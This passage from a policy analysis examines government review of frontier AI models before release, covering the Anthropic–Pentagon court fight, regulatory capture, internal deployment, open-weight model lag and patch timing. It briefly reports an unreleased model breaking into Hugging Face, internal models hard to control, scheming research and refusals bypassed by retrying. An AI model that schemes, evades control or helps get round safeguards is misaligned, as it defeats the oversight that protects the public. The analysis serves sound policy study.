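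This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, as Lin's ruling allows, but a much weaker reason to punish a contractor for using Claude in unrelated work. The government conceded that it had no statutory basis for that part of Hegseth's announcement.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The second designation stands for now. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive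 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

A developer challenging a blocked release would face similar difficulties. Judges may see different motives in the same events, especially if officials also have a plausible security reason. The court's speed would matter even more. Lin suspended the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. The Washington court refused to suspend them in April, citing an "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It took 200 days to reach a final decision. At 2026's pace, a leading developer would release about four models in 200 days.

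### Large developers and small ones

Companies can misuse a review too. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is now known as regulatory capture. In AI, this could mean rules that keep rivals out, or a regulator that relies so heavily on a few companies' expertise that it cannot challenge them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the draft of the White House's voluntary framework, while smaller companies had to wait to learn what it required.

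The fixed costs of a review favour large companies, even if nobody intends them to. A hypothetical review costing $5 million in staff and computing time would take 0.025% of annual revenue from a company earning $20 billion and 10% from one earning $50 million. Computing thresholds exempt most small developers, but a new company trying to compete at the frontier would have to pay.

Secret evidence adds to the disadvantage for start-ups, because one without a security clearance might be unable to see the test results that kept its model off the market. Anthropic obtained its top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

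The power to halt a model also gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's models. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the June order, and Amazon both invests in Anthropic and sells its own models. There is no public evidence that Amazon wanted a commercial advantage. Officials should not ignore reports from rivals, which can identify real flaws, but before acting on a report they should check whether other models have the same flaw.

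So far, not all large developers have acted as though they want a barrier to entry. OpenAI objected to the limited preview of GPT-5.6, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against the 90-day draft of the executive order. Their objections show that delay harms incumbents too. They might still support a review that was quick for them and expensive for newcomers.

### What each safeguard would do

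The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department publish guidance on the threat it is addressing and what a developer must do to resolve it. These and other common proposals guard against different misuses of the power to block release.

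| Danger | Safeguard | What it would prevent | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials invent a reason to block a critic's model | Published criteria | Orders based on dangers outside the list | Stretching a vague term such as "security risk" |
| Officials act on weak evidence or hide their motive | Written reasons | Unexplained orders and easy changes of story | Standard phrases with no real analysis |
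| Officials stall | Time limits | Indefinite delay | Fast reviews for friends and slow ones for critics |
| Officials exceed their powers | Quick court review | Unlawful orders that last for months | Private pressure on companies that don't sue |
| Officials single out one company | Equal treatment | Blocking one model while similar ones stay on sale | Harsh or costly rules that apply to everyone |
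| The president keeps a bad order in force | Congressional override | Some orders that Congress strongly opposes | Orders that the president defends with a veto |
| Large developers shape the rules | Open consultation and publicly funded testing | Rules that officials settle privately with a few companies | Better-funded lobbying |

In the Pentagon dispute, the law required Hegseth to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to explain to congressional committees which alternatives he had considered. He sent six identical notices that discussed no alternatives. The requirement to give written reasons did not stop the designation, but the missing analysis helped Anthropic win in California.

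Time limits would work better if the government also published how long each review took. Anyone could then see whether the government's critics waited longer than its allies. A difference would not prove favouritism, since some models are harder to test, but officials would have to explain it.

Courts can stop some informal pressure. In 1963 the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from sending book distributors "advisory" notices that hinted at prosecution, and in 2024 it confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech. But a developer has to be willing to sue the officials who will review its next model. Requiring officials to record every request to delay or change a release would at least preserve evidence of that pressure.

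A **congressional override** is a limited check because, since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can cancel an executive action only by passing a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end Trump's emergency declaration at the Mexican border, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto. Congress could avoid this problem by making every restriction expire after a fixed period unless Congress votes to extend it, but a justified restriction might then lapse because Congress was slow or divided.

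Treating all developers equally can conflict with helping small ones, because the same procedures cost small developers a larger share of their revenue. A law could apply the same safety threshold to everyone and fund small companies' tests.

### Public rules and secret tests

Published criteria seem to conflict with the classified benchmark in Trump's executive order. The hacking tasks need to stay secret, but a government that publishes nothing can decide it dislikes a model and then look for a test the model fails.

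The conflict mostly disappears if the law makes the rules public and keeps the test questions secret, as schools do with a syllabus and an exam. A government could state publicly that it will restrict any model that can take over a defended corporate network without human help, and explain who decides, by when and how to appeal. It could keep secret which network it uses for the test and what software flaws that network contains.

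The law could require officials to deposit a secret threshold with a court or a congressional committee before testing begins, to stop them from changing it after seeing a result. A judge could later compare the sealed threshold with the one officials applied. This comparison would not show that the test was any good, so a second group of testers with security clearances would need to be able to repeat the test.

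A developer also needs enough information to answer the case against it. In an August 2026 ruling on the Chinese sensor maker Hesai, the D.C. Circuit applied a useful minimum standard. Before the government labels a company a security threat, officials must disclose the unclassified material they rely on and let the company reply in writing, unless there is a specific need for urgency. For a model, the disclosure could include the type of danger, the safeguard that failed and what a repair must achieve. If the decisive evidence is classified, a judge can examine it in private, but a developer that cannot see it will struggle to point out mistakes. Lawyers and technical experts with security clearances could check the evidence on behalf of small companies, if the government approved enough of them in advance.

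## Models that a review at release does not reach

Even with fair procedures, a review before general availability covers only the models a developer puts on sale, not those it keeps for itself. It also has little power over foreign developers, and its findings can go out of date when the model changes.

### Models that stay inside the company

The OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, so a review at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They say both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe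 these models can be safely released. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. The sources are anonymous, so the scale of the problem is hard to judge, but Anthropic concedes that the danger begins before release.

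Research since 2025 describes the risks of models used inside the companies that develop them, which a review at release does not reach. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. They may also let a model change the company's code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) add the risk that an employee misuses or steals the model.

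A model that helps build its successor could corrupt the successor's training data. A government that reviewed only the successor would then have to detect the fault without having examined the model that caused it.

Internal use can last for months, as it did with GPT-4. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. METR is known to have had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before launch, but OpenAI may have used the model internally for longer.

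### Whether release rules prolong internal use

A rule that applies only at release lets a company use an unreviewed model for its own research. A slower or stricter review makes this more attractive. At a minimum, the company gets extra internal use of the model while it waits. It might also skip some releases. If a government review and a partner preview together take ten weeks, and the company has a better model every seven, it may submit only every second model.

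Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become reluctant to sell models that greatly speed up AI research, even without a review, because their customers include competitors. A demanding review could persuade an undecided company not to sell such a model.

The main pressure to release a model is financial. Frontier models are expensive to train, and a company that holds one back loses sales to rivals that release theirs. Internal research may pay off eventually, but a public release brings in subscription revenue sooner.

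No published study appears to examine whether release rules have lengthened internal use, and the indirect evidence is thin. The government's request to limit GPT-5.6 delayed its public launch by 13 days, but selected customers had access during that time. The employees in Mills's report want to hold models back because they think the models are dangerous, so their debate is not evidence that regulation lengthens internal use.

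A better test would compare how long companies used their models internally before the US review began in June 2026 with how long they have done so since. Anthropic published the date it began using Mythos Preview internally, but outsiders often don't know that date for other models. A law could require every developer to report it, which would take almost no effort.

Longer internal use is less worrying if the company spends the time on safety testing than if it has the model design its successor with broad access to the company's systems.

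### Open weights cannot be reviewed twice

Once a model's weights are public, its developer loses the safeguards that work only when the developer runs the model, and the refusals trained into the model offer little protection. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI, July 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusal by retrying a few times.

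CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) says that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are. A reviewer should therefore judge an open-weight model, before its weights are published, by what it can do with its safeguards removed.

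Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, would withhold the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards and gave selected security partners access. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 did better than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws, but worse at turning flaws into attacks. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication.

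Releasing such models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after safeguards prevented it from using leading American models for the work. An organisation that holds a copy of the weights can keep its data private and does not depend on a provider that might withdraw the model.

### How far behind the best open models are

An American review could cover American open-weight models, which the voluntary framework reportedly exempts. A company in Beijing could still publish its weights, so the review's value depends partly on how soon foreign developers catch up with American ones.

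On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that a closed model had reached the same general ability score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores even earlier with private models.

The lag when the weights come out is more useful for judging a review, because it measures how long only closed models had the ability. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was 64 days. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a longer average lag for the first months of 2026.

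Open models are further behind in hacking. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. On 8 December, UK AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days later, on 4 November.

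The finding that Kimi matches Mythos 5 rests on few attempts. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi took over one network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 did so in 2 of 10. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Two newer OpenAI models had already completed the hardest network, but neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 did.

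Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models. An analysis on the LessWrong forum, *how far behind are open models*, found that they lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

### How much time a national review protects

Suppose a closed American model has a dangerous ability that its safeguards fail to contain, and an open-weight model with the same ability will appear *G* days after the planned launch. Without a review, attackers can use the American model from the day it launches.

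If a review holds the model for *D* days and then clears it unchanged, attackers have to wait for whichever comes first, the delayed launch or the open model. The protected time is therefore

*min(D, G)*

If officials refuse the release, or the developer makes a repair that works, the protected time is *G*. Even a perfect national review cannot keep the ability from attackers for longer than *G* unless it also slows the open developer.

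Based on these measurements, a 30-day hold protects for the full 30 days, because the shortest gap is 64 days. A 90-day hold would outlast that gap by 26 days, during which customers could not use the model but attackers could download an equivalent.

If the ability stays dangerous for one year, until defences catch up, and the harm is spread evenly over that year, a refusal or a successful repair prevents *G*/365 of the harm. Both assumptions are invented.

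| Measurement | Ability | Gap | Share of the year's harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | General | 64 days | 18% |
| Edwards and Emberson, average from January to May 2026 | General | 4 months | 33% |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | 33% to 58% |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | 50% to 58% |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | 148 days | 41% |

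In the earlier invented example, a one-month review broke even if it prevented about 48% of the harm it caught. Under the one-year assumption, that requires a gap of about 174 days. Some of the hacking estimates are longer than that and others are shorter, so a review can still be useful despite foreign models, but they could easily determine whether it is worth doing.

The gap itself may depend on the review. Some developers train their models on answers from closed ones, so delaying an American model could delay its imitators too. If an imitator depended completely on the American model, a 30-day hold followed by a successful repair would protect for *G* + 30 days. The dependence seems only partial for GLM-5.3, because Z.ai says it improved the model's hacking by letting it practise in controlled environments.

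A review of American open weights faces a harder limit. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher general score, had already been available for almost four weeks. Blocking Ergo might have kept some specialised skill out of circulation, but attackers would still have had access to a stronger general model.

Governments can still test foreign models for early warning of their capabilities. On 23 July, the American and British institutes published a joint assessment of the earlier Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Moonshot had announced that it would release the weights at the end of that month. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. Its successor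 caught up with June's best closed models within months, so a low score may not be reassuring for long.

### Time to repair software

Delaying a model's public release can give defenders time to fix many security bugs. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Nobody knows how many of those bugs attackers would have found, but attackers can no longer use them against an updated browser.

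Mozilla could do this only because it had the model when the public did not. Project Glasswing's first partners got Mythos Preview 211 days before Moonshot published the weights of a model comparable to Mythos 5.

A fix also does not protect people who have yet to install it, and attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 Firefox fixes into working attacks, and 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows into ways of taking full control of a computer.

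Suppose a software maker takes 45 days to find and fix a flaw, and a hospital takes another 90 to install the update. With a gap of 148 days, the hospital finishes 13 days before the open model arrives. With a gap of 64 days, it remains exposed for 71 days after the model arrives, and attackers can learn from the published fix throughout that time. Helping the hospital install updates faster could then matter more than extending the review.

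The wave of critical flaw disclosures nicknamed "Black October" suggests that repair is valuable but has limits. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote afterwards that AI's cyber risks had started to materialise, but also thought that the strain on security teams looked like the system working, as more people joined the effort to patch the internet.

The argument is weaker for biology. Software makers can send out an update overnight, but screening orders for synthetic DNA requires cooperation from many companies and governments, and a few months may not be enough to arrange it.

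### A reviewed model can become more capable

Fifty-nine days after releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model. In the announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company attributed every improvement to post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data. A reviewer who had approved GLM-5.2 in June would have had little idea of what the same base model could do in August. Because GLM-5.2's weights were public, other groups with enough skill and computing power could also have retrained it.

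A model can also do more without retraining. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study that rated hacking tasks by how long they take human experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded at half of the tasks that take experts about 3.1 hours. When researchers reran its failures and let it process up to 10 million tokens, or word fragments, it succeeded at half of the tasks that take 10.5 hours. If running a model gets cheaper, attackers will be able to afford that many tokens, so a review should report how results change with spending.

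UK AISI's results for Mythos 5 also changed. In June, the model failed to complete one network, Doing Life, but both of its successes in the December tests were on that network. Luck or changes to the network could explain the difference.

Existing rules give little guidance on when a change calls for a new assessment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* found that under the EU's Code of Practice, providers largely decide for themselves whether a change is material. California and New York do not define which changes require an updated disclosure between regular reports.

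A full review of every update would be unworkable, so a developer could rerun a short set of tests after each significant change and return to the reviewer if the model's score rose by more than an agreed amount. The developer should also return if it gave the model important new tools, such as unsupervised access to other companies' networks. Once a model's weights are published, the people changing it may be anonymous, so testers would have to try retraining it themselves before publication.

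### Reviewing earlier, and more than once

The argument for reviewing a model at release is that testers can examine a nearly finished product and the safeguards customers will face. Reviews at other times allow different checks.

| When officials act | What they can examine | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Security, computing plans and testing plans | What the model will be able to do |
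| Start of internal use | Abilities, staff access and monitoring | Public safeguards and later changes |
| General availability | The near-final model and its safeguards | Harm during internal use and later changes |
| Continuously | Updates, incidents and patterns of misuse | Most uses of downloaded weights |

At the start of training, officials have no model to test, but they can ask whether the company is able to protect the one it plans to build. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. Requiring approval at this point would be crude, because officials would be relying on forecasts to halt a project.

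The start of internal use is a more promising time for review. Delaney and colleagues want a developer to write a risk report whenever it begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would cover the model's means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. A model skilled at hacking has the means, tests that tempt it to misbehave give evidence of motive, and its access to company systems determines its opportunity. Regulators would receive the details about dangerous insiders confidentially, since publishing them could help a thief.

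It can be hard to say when internal use begins, because staff may try several versions while training continues. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests focusing on "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data and maintaining the systems the company uses to develop its models. A law could start the duty when a model first does such work, so an engineer asking an early version a few questions would not trigger it.

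Officials would also have trouble telling whether a company had complied, since internal use involves no product launch or customer complaints. Nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants to deal with a similar problem, and drug companies must send the FDA their plans before they begin trials. METR's staff do something comparable inside Anthropic, but at the company's invitation.

For a hosted model from a domestic developer, the best arrangement is probably a report and a capability test when privileged internal use begins, a shorter check of the safeguards before release, and new tests after major changes. The developer could not avoid the first test by keeping the model private, which would remove one reason to prolong internal use. Much of the work would also be done before launch, so customers might wait less.

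Requiring official approval before internal use would be harder to justify than requiring a report. Waiting for approval would delay safety research on the new model along with its other uses, while foreign developers could continue as before. An order halting only particular internal uses, such as having the model train its successor, would let researchers keep studying a model that officials considered dangerous.
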